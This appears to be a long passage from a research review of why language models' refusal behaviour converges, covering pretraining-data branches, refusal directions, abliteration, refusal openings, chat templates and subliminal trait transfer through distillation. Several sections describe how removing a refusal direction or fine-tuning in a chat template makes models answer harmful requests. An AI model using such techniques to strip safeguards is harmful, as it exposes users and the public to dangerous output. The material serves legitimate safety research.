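$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{2.7^2}{n} + \frac{2.1^2}{nm}}$$

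Measuring a corpus with one model gives an error of about 3.4 points, nearly as large as the 3.5-point standard deviation between corpora. Comparing two corpora using one model each ranked them in the opposite order from their six-model averages 23.4% of the time. Adding pretraining runs reduces the error more than adding post-training seeds does. Three runs with one seed each lower it to 2.0 points, while four seeds on one run lower it only to 2.9.

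### Changing the last part of pretraining

Researchers can avoid some of this noise by branching from a single run. *Similar Models Learn Differently* starts from a checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B trained on 49 billion tokens and creates six branches, each pretrained on a different final 500 million tokens. The six datasets are ordinary web text, filtered web text, discussions of values and AI behavior, safety-related text, mathematics and synthetic educational text. The safety-related text contains harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those answers, drawn partly from BeaverTails and other public safety datasets. All six branches then had identical post-training.

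After supervised fine-tuning, the web and safety branches refused harmful requests about equally often (89.5% and 88.2% on average over three test sets). Preference training on general data that didn't target safety then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in the web branch and 24.0 in the safety branch. Reinforcement learning on arithmetic also lowered it more in the web branch (16.9 points) than in the safety branch (6.1), although both learned to find greatest common divisors equally well.

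Two further branches trained on the same safety text and filtered web text, but in opposite orders. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, preference training lowered refusal by 2.6 points when the safety text came last and by 12.7 points when it came first. The same difference appeared on the other two test sets.

Refusal phrases in the pretraining text don't seem to explain the protection. The branch trained on discussions of values and AI behavior had more explicit refusal language in its training text than the safety branch, but overall it kept no more of its refusals than the web branch. Educational text, which has no obvious connection to safety, gave partial protection. The safety branch also refused more harmless requests, so it kept a general tendency to refuse.

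The effect shrank as the final text became a smaller share of pretraining. With the same 500 million tokens, the safety branch's advantage fell from 9.1 points at 49 billion tokens to 3.0 at 504 billion and about 0.5 at 4 trillion. One per cent of 4 trillion is 40 billion tokens, which is a large amount of safety text but less than the roughly 51 billion tokens in OLMo 2 1B's second pretraining stage. A developer could therefore affect how much refusal survives by including enough safety text late in pretraining.

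*Similar Models Learn Differently* repeated the comparison on Pythia-1B and found an effect in the same direction. Refusal fell by 25.3 points in the web branch and 10.5 in the safety branch, although the safety branch had started lower. The study's evidence on convergence is limited because it repeated post-training with three seeds but did not repeat the final pretraining stage, so it can't separate the effect of the text from random variation in that stage. It also reports only overall refusal rates, which don't show whether the branches kept or lost refusals on the same prompts.

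Measurements of the models' activations and weights haven't explained the difference in refusal either. When the group projected activations onto a refusal direction, the web and safety branches didn't separate cleanly. Preference training changed the weights of both branches by almost the same amount, which rules out the explanation that the safety branch kept its refusals because its weights barely changed.

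### Refusal directions in separate runs

Chang and colleagues tested whether separate runs also refuse by the same mechanism, using twelve models built from the three DCLM-Baseline runs with four post-training seeds per run. Removing a model's own refusal direction raised the share of plain harmful requests it answered, as labeled by the judge, from 22–30% to 80–98%. Removing a random direction changed the share by at most 2.5 percentage points.

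The best direction came from layers 9 to 11 of 16 (counting from zero) in all twelve models, but the search covered only the first 12 layers. The token position varied much more, from the last template token to the seventh from last, and it varied even between models from the same run. Differences in token position between released models may therefore mean very little.

The causal tests matched the pattern in the raw cosines, which are high within a run and close to zero between runs. A direction from another model of the same run worked as well as the model's own, with a mean relative effect of 1.01. A direction from a separate run had almost no effect until it was orthogonally aligned, which raised its mean relative effect to 0.90. The mean was 0.04 when the alignment map came from mismatched prompts. The aligned direction had at least half the effect of the model's own direction in 11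 of the 12 models, and its relative effect in the other model was 0.43.

This is good evidence that separate runs have interchangeable refusal directions once their coordinates are aligned. Some of the alignment may come from the chat template, though, because leaving template tokens out of the fit made it much weaker in one run's models.

This drop has at least two possible explanations. The refusal directions come from template positions, so a map fitted on other tokens may lack the information required there. Or the runs may correspond only at the template tokens, which all of them processed in the same format during post-training. The group didn't test whether the directions found without template tokens still affect refusal, which would help distinguish these explanations.

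The three runs differ only in seed. They share a corpus, safety data, a chat template, refusal openings and an architecture, so every competing explanation predicts that their geometry will match, and even a perfect match would not favour one explanation over another. The relative effect of 0.90 is most useful as a reference for later comparisons. Because the group has released its post-trained models, researchers could measure the same effect between models trained on different corpora, and between models trained on the two sets of safety data, without any new training.

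### From geometry to individual refusals

Separate runs refuse different prompts, which is a little surprising if they share a refusal mechanism up to rotation. The mechanism may work the same way in each run but respond to a given prompt with different strength. Projections onto the refusal direction support this explanation. At the layer and position that Chang and colleagues had fixed in advance, the projections correlated at 0.93–0.98 within runs but at only 0.42–0.67 between runs.

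The group then compared pairs of models from separate runs on the same corpus, checking for each prompt whether the model with the larger projection also refused more often. At layer 13 and the last template token, the correlation between the difference in projection and the difference in refusal was 0.575 across 72 pairs from 24 corpora. At the layer and position fixed in advance, it was 0.306. The group chose the later layer, 13, after exploring the DCLM-Baseline models, but registered that choice before testing it on the other corpora.

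A correlation doesn't show that the projection causes the refusal, so they also changed the projection directly. On each prompt, they gave an edited model $M$ the projection that a model $O$ from another run had on the same prompt, after putting both on a common scale. They always moved $M$'s activations along $M$'s own refusal direction. If $M'$ is the edited model and $M_{\text{pair}}$ is another model from $M$'s run, the share of the gap that the edit closes is

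$$\text{closure} = \frac{r(M',O) - r(M,O)}{r(M,M_{\text{pair}}) - r(M,O)}$$

where $r$ is the corrected correlation between two refusal profiles. Suppose $M$ and $O$ correlate at 0.82, the edit raises this to 0.90, and two models from $M$'s run correlate at 0.984. The closure is then $0.08/0.164$, or about 0.49.

Across twelve such edits, the mean closure was 0.492 (range 0.395 to 0.622). The overall refusal rate hardly changed, so the edits mostly affected which prompts the model refused. When the group gave $M$ the same projections but assigned them to the wrong prompts, $M$'s profile moved away from $O$'s, with a closure of −1.229. The same edit at layer 11 had almost no effect, with a mean closure of 0.029.

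A single number per prompt accounts for about half of the difference between two runs' refusal profiles. This supports a shared final step, in which both models turn a signal along one direction into a refusal. It is weaker evidence about the earlier steps, because layer 13 is near the end of a 16-layer network and two models could compute that signal in quite different ways. The signal is probably not just the finished decision to refuse. When the group controlled for the refusal that the model's output layer would already predict at that point, the correlation between the differences only fell from 0.575 to 0.528.

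The harmfulness direction was less useful, because projections onto it mostly reflected how the request ended. In four of the 75 runs, each on a different corpus, the last token explained only 3–5% of the variation, and the projections correlated at 0.13–0.18 with those of other runs on the same corpus. Chang and colleagues don't know what the direction represents there. Three runs per corpus were enough to find these exceptions, but researchers with one run per corpus could easily have mistaken them for an effect of the pretraining text.

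### Pythia models with different seeds

Research on Pythia, an older family of open models, supports the geometric part of this account but doesn't cover refusal. McCann found that the coordinates of separate Pythia-70m runs differ by seemingly random rotations. A steering vector (a direction that changes a model's behavior when added to its activations) could therefore have the opposite effect when used in another run without being rotated. When Chang and colleagues removed unrotated refusal directions, they found almost no effect rather than a reversal.

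In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues studied fifty pretraining runs of Pythia models on one corpus, the Pile. They evaluated base models, so the results don't show how the seed affects refusal after post-training. Giving all the models identical safety training could test this. Because the Pile dates from 2020, the experiment would provide a second test on text from before chat assistants, with more seeds than DataDecide has.

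### Filtering and rewriting harmful text

The DataDecide experiments vary the source of the pretraining text but not its treatment of harm. Safety Pretraining, a set of variants of the 1.7-billion-parameter model SmolLM2, comes closer to varying that treatment. One variant was trained only on text that classifiers had rated safe. Others were also trained on unsafe passages rewritten as educational material, tags that mark harmful content, example refusals, or a combination of these.

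In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) tested whether these variants depend on a single direction to refuse. They counted how many of 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts each variant refused before and after they removed one direction from its activations. The variant with safe text and rewritten passages at first refused more of the harmful prompts than any other, but it stopped refusing many of them after the removal. The variant with all the ingredients still refused most of the harmful prompts. They conclude that combining several kinds of safety-related data spreads refusal over more of the network.

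If so, pretraining text would affect refusal geometry, which an explanation based on inductive bias doesn't predict. But this is uncertain because of how Agnihotri and colleagues found their directions. They centred the harmful and harmless activations separately and then took the direction of greatest variation. Centring each set separately removes the difference between the two averages, which is how Arditi and colleagues define the refusal direction. Agnihotri and colleagues may therefore have removed a different direction, and a variant that kept refusing may still have depended on a single direction that their method missed.

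The variant trained on safe text is the closest existing test of pretraining without harm-related text. It still refused some harmful prompts, and removing a direction still reduced its refusals, much as in the variant trained on unfiltered text. This is not strong evidence against the idea that refusal builds on a concept of harm learned in pretraining, because text classified as safe probably still includes plenty of news, history and fiction about people being harmed. The study has only one pretraining run per variant. With 50 harmful prompts, the standard error of a single refusal rate can be as large as 7 percentage points, so only large differences between variants are informative.

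## Experiments that change the refusal examples or the chat template

Post-training takes far less compute than pretraining, so researchers can keep one model fixed and change only its refusal examples, training objective or chat template. Chang and colleagues replaced the safety data, which changes several things at once. Other experiments make much smaller changes, such as changing the first word of a refusal.

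### Why repeated openings would concentrate refusal

Labunets argues that refusal runs through so few directions because refusals begin in so few ways. His argument rests on the gradient of the training loss at the first token of the answer, which takes only a few steps to derive. From the last-layer activation $\mathbf{h}$ and the output vectors in the columns of $W$, the model computes a score $o_k$ for each token $k$, and it turns the scores into probabilities $p_k = e^{o_k}/\sum_j e^{o_j}$. If the training answer begins with token $r$, the loss is

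$$\ell = -\log p_r = -o_r + \log \sum_j e^{o_j}$$

The derivative of the second term with respect to $o_k$ is $p_k$. The first term adds $-1$ when $k = r$ and nothing otherwise. The derivative with respect to all the scores is therefore $\mathbf{p} - \mathbf{e}$, where $\mathbf{e}$ has a 1 at position $r$ and zeros elsewhere. Since $\mathbf{o} = W^\top\mathbf{h}$ plus a constant, the chain rule gives

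$$\mathbf{g} = \nabla_{\mathbf{h}}\,\ell = W(\mathbf{p} - \mathbf{e})$$

If the refusals of two requests start with the same token, their gradients differ only by $W(\mathbf{p}_1 - \mathbf{p}_2)$, which is small when the model makes similar predictions for the two. If they start with different tokens $r$ and $s$, the gradients also differ by $\mathbf{w}_s - \mathbf{w}_r$, the difference between those tokens' output vectors. Every gradient shrinks as the model learns, because $\mathbf{p}$ approaches $\mathbf{e}$.

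Training changes activations only indirectly, though, by changing the weights. If $J$ is the derivative of the activation with respect to the weights, one small step of size $\eta$ changes the activation by about $-\eta JJ^\top\mathbf{g}$. The inner product of this change with the gradient $\mathbf{g}$ is $-\eta\|J^\top\mathbf{g}\|^2$, which is never positive. So the activation moves against the gradient, but not necessarily in exactly the opposite direction. Labunets measures the actual change by taking one tiny step on one example, recording the new activation and then restoring the weights.

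The lemma about the stable rank of the training targets follows from counting. Each refusal has one first token, so the columns of the target matrix don't overlap, and its squared singular values are the counts of each first token. The stable rank is therefore one divided by the most common opening's share. Eighty refusals with the same opening give a stable rank of 1, and four openings with 20 refusals each give 4. If the four openings have 60, 10, 5 and 5 refusals, the stable rank is 80/60, or about 1.33. Adding a few alternative phrasings to a dataset where most refusals start with "I" would therefore barely change the stable rank.

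### Tests on a model with frozen weights

Labunets tested parts of this argument on OLMo 2 1B Instruct without training it further. He took 60 prompts from each of seven datasets and looked at how one tiny training step would change the activations. Steps towards the model's own refusals moved the activations along the refusal direction, while steps towards random English words moved them the opposite way. For refusals, the changes had stable ranks of about 1 to 3, although 60 prompts would allow up to 60. At layer 7, the earliest layer where removing the direction clearly worked, the main axis of change had an average cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction.

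These results connect the refusal direction to the first word of the answer, but they are weak evidence about where the direction came from. The Instruct model already refuses through this direction, so any step that makes a refusal more likely would probably move activations along it, whatever created it. At layer 7, the overlap between the other directions of change and those of the model's refusals also depended more on the dataset than on whether the target answer was a refusal.

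Labunets varied only the openings of the refusals. He took 80 harmful prompts that the model refuses with an answer starting with "I" and paired them with refusals drawn from pools of 1 to 16 phrases, each with a different first token. Larger pools generally gave gradients with a higher stable rank. At the last layer, the increase levelled off quickly and was partly masked by the model's unchanged predictions. The stable rank was 1.9 to 2.5 times as high at layer 7 as at the last layer.

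The measured ratios are better evidence here than the idealised theorem, which allows a linear map between layers to change the stable rank by a factor of up to the square of the map's condition number. One map that Labunets fitted from layer 15 to layer 7 had a condition number of about 15 on the directions it used, so the theorem would allow a change by a factor of more than 200. The stable rank of 80 gradients always lies between 1 and 80, so this bound does not exclude any possible value.

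He also chose nine sets of 80 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak whose dataset answers had between 1 and 16 different first tokens. In sets with more varied first tokens, the model's activations had a higher stable rank, and removing the refusal direction had a somewhat smaller effect. This is hard to interpret. The model computes these activations before it writes any answer, and its weights were frozen, so the dataset answers could not affect the activations during the test. They may have affected them through earlier training, because the model's safety data includes WildJailbreak. But prompts that get more varied answers may also be more varied themselves.

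### Fine-tuning with one to sixteen openings

The fine-tuning experiment avoids this problem because it changes only the refusals, not the prompts. Labunets trained five copies of the Instruct model to refuse the same 40 harmless chemistry questions. Depending on the copy, the refusals used 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens, spread as evenly as possible across the questions. The lemma gives stable ranks of 1, 4, 8, 10 and 13.3 for these targets. The last two are lower than the number of first tokens because 40 refusals don't divide evenly among 12 or 16 tokens.

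He compared the copies at the first checkpoint where each refused at least 60% of the questions. With more openings, the activations had a higher stable rank, mostly in the middle and late layers, and removing the refusal direction prevented fewer refusals. He also followed two of the copies through training. Removing the direction lowered the refusal rate by at most 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 points with 16, a difference of seven refusals on 40 questions.

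This is fairly direct evidence that the choice of openings affects how concentrated refusal becomes, but the experiment is very small, with one fine-tuned model per number of openings. Labunets also tested each direction on the same questions he used to estimate it. The amount of training mattered too. In both copies, removing the direction had the largest effect when the refusal rate first peaked, and the effect shrank with further training, even though the openings stayed the same. The copies took different numbers of steps to reach 60% refusal, so they differed in training even when their refusal rates matched.

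Starting from the Instruct model is a bigger problem for the question of convergence, because that model already had a refusal mechanism and training on the chemistry refusals may have built on it. A base model would have to develop one from much less. The derivation also covers only supervised fine-tuning and the first token, whereas most developers go on to use preference training or reinforcement learning.

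Even a larger version of this experiment would show only that repeated openings produce few directions in each model. Researchers could test whether they also produce the same directions in different models by training copies of one base model on refusals that are identical except for a fixed opening word. If the first word sets the direction, copies trained with the same word should have more similar directions than copies trained with different words.

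### Refusals without a refusal statement

*Refuse without Refusal* found that changing the openings of refusals greatly changed model behavior. If openings only concentrated refusal in fewer directions, the refusal profile would have stayed about the same. The study separates a typical refusal into a statement ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and a rationale, which explains what is wrong with the request. The researchers fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests. Every condition used the same requests, and a Llama model rewrote the answers with as few wording changes as possible.

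They then tested the models on harmful requests and on harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to blow up a balloon. The table gives the percentage of requests that Llama 3.1 8B answered. Lower is better for AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, which contain harmful requests, and higher is better for XSTest-Safe and OKTest, which contain harmless ones.

| Answers to harmful requests in training | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct | XSTest-Safe | OKTest |
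|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-style statement, then rationale | 2 | 2 | 39 | 41 |
| "Thank you for asking!", then rationale | 2 | 4 | 44 | 46 |
| One of 15 varied statements, then rationale | 2 | 2 | 55 | 55 |
| Rationale, then statement | 2 | 4 | 60 | 54 |
| Rationale only | 2 | 6 | 71 | 60 |

All five versions refused nearly all the harmful requests, but the version trained on rationales alone answered far more of the harmless ones. Mistral 7B showed the same pattern, and its XSTest-Safe score rose from 49% to 75%. The neutral prefix contains no refusal, yet it caused nearly as many false refusals as the usual statement. The regularity of the opening therefore seems to matter as well as its meaning, which fits Labunets's argument.

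A test with keywords supports this in part. The researchers chose five words that often occur in harmful requests and made one version for each, adding the refusal statement only to answers about requests containing that word. With the statement tied to "shoot", the model answered 72% of 50 harmless questions containing the word, compared with 88–90% in the other four versions. For "steal", the figures were 52% and 64–70%. The effect was much less clear for "money". Compliance fell from 60% with rationales alone to 36% in the version tied to that word, but it also fell to 42% in all four versions tied to other words. Only 6 points of the drop, or three questions, were specific to the keyword.

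Stock openings could therefore make two models similar in both their refusal profiles and their refusal geometry. Models trained on refusals that open with "I'm sorry" may learn to react to the same alarming words, and so refuse the same harmless questions. The study doesn't test this directly, because it reports overall refusal rates without comparing which prompts different models refuse. Its main experiments also don't measure refusal directions, so they can't show whether models trained on rationales alone spread refusal over more directions.

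Gradients can't fully explain the effect either, because it also appeared without any training. The study repeated its comparison by placing a few example conversations, two of them about safety, before each prompt. The Llama base model answered 52% of the XSTest-Safe questions when the two safety examples contained a refusal statement and a rationale, and 81% when they contained only rationales. The base model must therefore already have associated stock refusals with a cruder way of deciding what to refuse, as would be expected if it had seen such refusals in its pretraining text.

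### Changing the training objective

A developer can also keep the same requests and change the training method. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with fine-tuning on answers preceded by written reasoning about whether the request is safe, and with ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They then computed refusal directions from 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts and compared the methods' directions layer by layer within each base model, where raw cosines are meaningful.

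In all three base models, the directions from ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO were closer to each other than either was to the direction from reasoning. In Gemma, the cosine between ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO was about 0.8 in the middle layers and 0.72 in the late ones. For comparison, models that Chang and colleagues built from the same pretraining run with different post-training seeds had a mean cosine of 0.947. The models and procedures differ, but the gap suggests that changing the method had a real effect. The choice of prompts probably doesn't explain the gap, since resampling them mostly gave directions with cosines above 0.9. The exception was Qwen, where the cosines dropped to 0.7–0.8 in early and middle layers.

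Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the training objective, and not only the data, shapes the geometry, but the data also differed somewhat between conditions. The two kinds of fine-tuning used 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 from BeaverTails, while ORPO, which needs pairs of answers, used a different set of 11,179 prompts. The reasoning condition also added new text written by GPT-4o, so it changed what the model imitates as well as how it learns.

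This training also changes how answers begin, which might explain why it stands out. After it, Gemma and Qwen opened their answers to both harmful and harmless requests with a reasoning block, although Llama often skipped it. With such a block, the first token no longer separates refusing from complying, and the choice between them can come after the reasoning. On Labunets's account, the gradient at the first token would then carry almost no signal about refusal, and a refusal direction measured before the answer should look different. The size of the direction doesn't neatly match which models wrote the block. It rose gradually through the layers in both Qwen and Llama, without the peak in the middle layers that ordinary fine-tuning produced, even though Llama often skipped the block. In Gemma it was largest in two separate groups of layers.

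False refusals fit the idea somewhat better. Gemma refused 36.0% of 250 harmless XSTest prompts after ordinary fine-tuning, 31.6% after ORPO and 0.8% after training with reasoning. With reasoning, Qwen's rate fell from 62.4% to 24.0% and Llama's from 59.6% to 42.8%. But reasoning before answering might itself prevent false refusals, so the opening isn't the only possible cause. A useful control would put the reasoning after the refusal.

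Nguyen and colleagues also looked for the parts of each network that produce refusal. They replaced the output of one component on a harmful request with its output on a harmless one, and measured how much this changed the model's preference for refusing. A score of 1 means the replacement removed the preference completely, and a negative score means it made refusal more likely. After ordinary fine-tuning, the strongest component in Llama was an attention head in layer 30 that suppressed refusal (−0.33). After training with reasoning, it was the feed-forward step in layer 31, which promoted refusal (+0.90). In Qwen, feed-forward steps had the largest effects under all three methods.

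These lists of components are less reliable than the directions. When the group resampled the prompts, the new ranking of Gemma's components had an average correlation of only 0.45 with the original after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.39 after ORPO. That could mean that many components contribute about equally. The model's behavior is also noisy. One Gemma checkpoint, run twice under the same settings, refused 18 of 256 harmless prompts in only one of the two runs. Each combination of base model and method has only one training run, so seed effects remain unknown.

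The study doesn't compare directions across the three base models, but its results make it harder to attribute convergence to the requests alone. If two developers train on the same harmful requests but only one adds reasoning to the answers, their models may well end up with different refusal geometry.

### Whether refusal depends on the template tokens

None of these experiments change the chat template. In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) propose that chat models rely too heavily on it. They suggest that the model gathers information about the request at the template tokens before the answer and bases its safety decision largely on that information. They report this pattern in a variety of chat models and connect it to the models' vulnerability to jailbreaks. They also find that detaching the safety mechanism from the template region is a promising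 way to reduce that vulnerability.

Changing the template at test time gives similar evidence. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) measured how often three small chat models gave harmful answers to HarmBench requests under different formats. Removing the markers for the user's and assistant's turns raised the rate from 12.2% to 22.3% in Llama 3.2 3B, from 11.6% to 17.8% in Gemma 2 2B and from 17.7% to 48.8% in Qwen 2.5 3B. All three models learned to refuse in a chat format, but evidently depend on it to very different degrees.

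This doesn't mean that a shared template causes convergence. Any template might have the same effect, because the tokens just before the answer are the natural place for a model to gather the information it needs. Chang and colleagues' alignment relied heavily on template tokens, but all their runs used the same template. Researchers have to change the template during training to test the effect of a different one.

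### Training with and without a chat template

Budathoki and colleagues did change the chat template during training, although they studied how well models keep an existing refusal mechanism rather than how models acquire one. They trained each of the three small chat models on the harmless Dolly instruction dataset, with a larger model from the same family as the teacher. The loss gave equal weight to the dataset's answers and the teacher's output probabilities. The training text used the family's chat template in one condition and a plain format with the headings "Instruction" and "Response" in the other. They tested every student with the chat template.

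Training with the chat template changed refusal much more than training with the plain format. The cosine between the student's refusal direction before and after training was 0.53 for Gemma, 0.75 for Llama and 0.54 for Qwen with the chat template, and 0.97 to 0.99 with the plain format. The gap between the averages of Gemma's harmful and harmless prompts along its refusal direction also shrank from 369 to 176 after chat-format training, but only to 356 after plain-format training.

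Part of this shift may come from the choice of prompts. Budathoki and colleagues computed the refusal direction from harmful SORRY-Bench requests and harmless Dolly prompts, and they had also trained the students on Dolly. If training changed how a student processes Dolly prompts in the chat format, the direction would move even if the student processed harmful requests as before. Recomputing the direction with harmless prompts from another source would show whether this happened.

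The behavior did change, however. The next table shows the percentage of SORRY-Bench requests that each student answered harmfully, under both test formats.

| Student and test format | Before training | Trained with chat template | Trained with plain format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, chat | 16.0 | 51.4 | 19.2 |
| Gemma, plain | 19.9 | 71.5 | 41.0 |
| Llama, chat | 26.7 | 30.9 | 27.4 |
| Llama, plain | 35.2 | 54.4 | 50.6 |
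| Qwen, chat | 36.3 | 41.0 | 34.9 |
| Qwen, plain | 44.9 | 54.1 | 57.7 |

After plain-format training, the share of harmful requests that the students answered rose by 13 to 21 percentage points in the plain format, but they refused almost as often as before when tested with the chat template. This suggests that refusal is partly specific to a template. However, chat-format training weakened refusal in both formats, and in Gemma and Llama it weakened refusal in the plain format more than plain-format training did.

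The students trained with the chat template also learned more of the task, as measured in that template. Gemma's score on ordinary instructions rose from 22.4 to 30.2, compared with 23.6 after plain-format training. A test that mixed the two formats suggests that refusal didn't erode more simply because the whole model changed more. With half the training examples in each format, Gemma already scored 29.6 but answered 38.9% of the harmful requests, compared with 51.4% when all the examples used the chat template. Using the template for the remaining half therefore eroded refusal further while barely raising the score.

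In Budathoki and colleagues' crossed comparison, the chat template did serious harm only when both the teacher and the Gemma student used it. The student then answered 51.4% of the SORRY-Bench requests, compared with 18.3% when only the student had the template, 16.9% when only the teacher had it, and 19.2% when neither did. This looks like an interaction, and it doesn't really support their view that the damage comes mainly from the student's template rather than the teacher's. Teacher and student may have to see the same format before the student can learn much from the teacher, and scores on ordinary tasks in the mixed conditions would help to check that. Ordinary fine-tuning without a teacher produced a similar template effect in Gemma (53.2% with the chat template and 28.7% without), so the effect doesn't depend on distillation.

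The group also removed the chat-trained students' directions and tested each model on 40 harmful requests. The share of harmful answers rose from 25% to 62.5% in Gemma and from 20% to 55% in Qwen. Both students therefore still refused largely through a single direction, even though it had rotated well away from the original. In Llama the share fell, but this is weak evidence because 9 of the 40 answers had become repetitive or off-topic.

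All the training used LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and learns a small low-rank update to them. Such updates may change refusal less than full training would, or change it differently. More importantly, all the students had learned to refuse in a chat template before the experiment. The results therefore show that later training can weaken refusal more in one format than in another, but not whether a model that first learned to refuse in a different template would have a different refusal direction.

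### The missing test of safety data against templates

A direct test would train one base model on each combination of two safety datasets and two chat templates. The datasets would contain different harmful requests, but the answers would have the same author and use the same openings, so that only the requests differ. Each template would be applied to all the post-training data, including harmless conversations. Researchers would train all the weights and use several seeds for each combination. Four seeds per combination would give 16 models without any new pretraining. Because the models share a pretraining run, raw cosine similarity is enough to compare their refusal directions.

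The 16 models form 120 pairs. In 24 of them, the models differ only in seed. In three groups of 32, they share only the safety data, only the template, or neither. If $\bar{c}_{\text{both}}$, $\bar{c}_{\text{data}}$ and $\bar{c}_{\text{template}}$ are the mean cosines of the pairs that share both factors, only the safety data and only the template, then

$$\text{template effect} = \bar{c}_{\text{both}} - \bar{c}_{\text{data}}, \qquad \text{data effect} = \bar{c}_{\text{both}} - \bar{c}_{\text{template}}$$

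Each model appears in 15 pairs, so a significance test should shuffle the labels of whole models rather than treat the pairs as independent.

Researchers should choose the template used for measurement as carefully as the one used for training. Templates A and B end in different tokens, and even a single model's activations will differ somewhat between them. If researchers measured each model only in its own template, this difference would look like an effect of training. They should therefore measure every direction under A, under B and under a third template, C, which gives every model the same text in a format it was not trained on.

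If the models still refuse under C, and a direction taken at C's last token still controls their refusals, then the mechanism doesn't depend on particular marker tokens. If the directions also match across A and B, a shared template can't be the reason that models converge. Copied formats would become a serious explanation if a direction worked well in a model's own template but had little effect under C, and if directions matched clearly better between models trained on the same template.

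Researchers have to report refusal rates with every measurement. If a model hardly refuses under C, they should rely on the addition test instead of the removal test. They could also collect refusal profiles from the same 16 models with little extra work. The profiles would show whether a new template leaves unchanged which prompts a model refuses, as the format explanation predicts, or changes this as much as changing the wording of refusals does.

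## Experiments with teacher and student models

Distillation experiments can show whether a student model's refusals depend on its teacher, because they vary which model writes the answers the student learns from. The proposed test of safety data against templates does not vary this. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). This accusation makes distillation a plausible explanation for similarities between released models.

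A student model can acquire a teacher's refusals in three ways. It can copy refusals in the teacher's answers, as it does when a developer trains on a public dataset of GPT-written refusals. It can learn from the teacher's full output probabilities, which show how close the teacher came to refusing even when it answered. It can also pick up a trait from text that contains no refusals, and this third way has been studied the most.

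### Subliminal learning and the shared starting model

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) used a system prompt to tell a model that it loved owls, then had it continue sequences of numbers. They filtered the output so that only numbers remained and fine-tuned another copy of the model on those numbers. This student model came to prefer owls too, an effect they called subliminal learning. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Owls* that the preference passed between models with the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

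A short calculation shows why the starting weights might matter. Suppose that teacher and student start from the same weights, and that the teacher acquires its trait through a small change $\Delta$ to them. Let $J$ be the derivative of the model's outputs on the number sequences with respect to its weights. The teacher's outputs on the numbers then shift by about $J\Delta$. If the student trains to match them under a squared-error loss, its first step is $\eta J^\top J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The inner product of this step with the teacher's change is

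$$\Delta \cdot \left(\eta J^\top J \Delta\right) = \eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the text is about. If $\Delta$ was a gradient step towards the trait, the student's step also makes the trait more likely. A student with different starting weights has a different derivative, so its step has no particular relation to $\Delta$. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) also bases its explanation on the derivatives that teacher and student share at the start. The calculation covers only small steps, so it can't show how much of a trait passes to the student in a full training run.

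Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, measured how the trait prompt shifted the teacher's average activations and how fine-tuning shifted the student's. In Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, the two shifts became closely aligned during training, while the cosine similarity stayed at about 0.1 for students trained on neutral numbers. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher as it wrote the numbers, almost nothing transferred. Distillation can therefore pass on a direction in activation space as well as a behavior, at least for traits like a fondness for cats. Transfer between different models seems to work poorly because each represents the trait differently. Steering OLMo 3 with its own trait vectors made it worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen wrote under the same traits.

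The effect is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a low-rank update, and that it depended on the prompt. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about its favorite animal with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with an empty one.

More recent work shows that neither low-rank updates nor a shared start is necessary for transfer. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, got transfer in a small Pythia model while training all its weights. They also varied what teacher and student had in common, using Pythia and DataDecide models. For each kind of pair, they trained many students on number sequences and counted those that favored the teacher's animal more than every control student did. The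 last column gives the median increase in the animal's probability among the students counted, in percentage points.

| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: the whole pretraining run | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: starting weights, not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: data order, not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 |
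| DataDecide: the whole pretraining run | 86% | 9.6 |
| DataDecide: starting weights, not corpus | 37% | 2.1 |
| DataDecide: corpus, not starting weights | 48% | 3.4 |
| DataDecide: neither | 37% | 2.5 |

Transfer still occurs between models from separate runs, but it is much weaker. It drops most when the models no longer share the whole run, and much the same happens with refusal profiles when the safety data is fixed.

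The advantage of a shared run disappeared when students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of the numbers it generated. In one set of tests with larger models and other model families, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But the teacher's probabilities include those for animal names, which give the student some direct information about the trait. When Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the loss, transfer fell sharply, with almost none from the 160-million-parameter Pythia model to the 410-million-parameter one.

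More complex traits may not transfer between model families at all. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen model to count letters, then trained student models on its answers to unrelated questions. A student with the same base model improved from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%. A Nemotron student scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

If refusal behaved like these traits, training on text without refusals could make two derivatives of one base model refuse in similar ways, but it would not explain well the similarities between Llama and Qwen. The four experiments below bear more directly on refusal.

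### Teachers steered to refuse less

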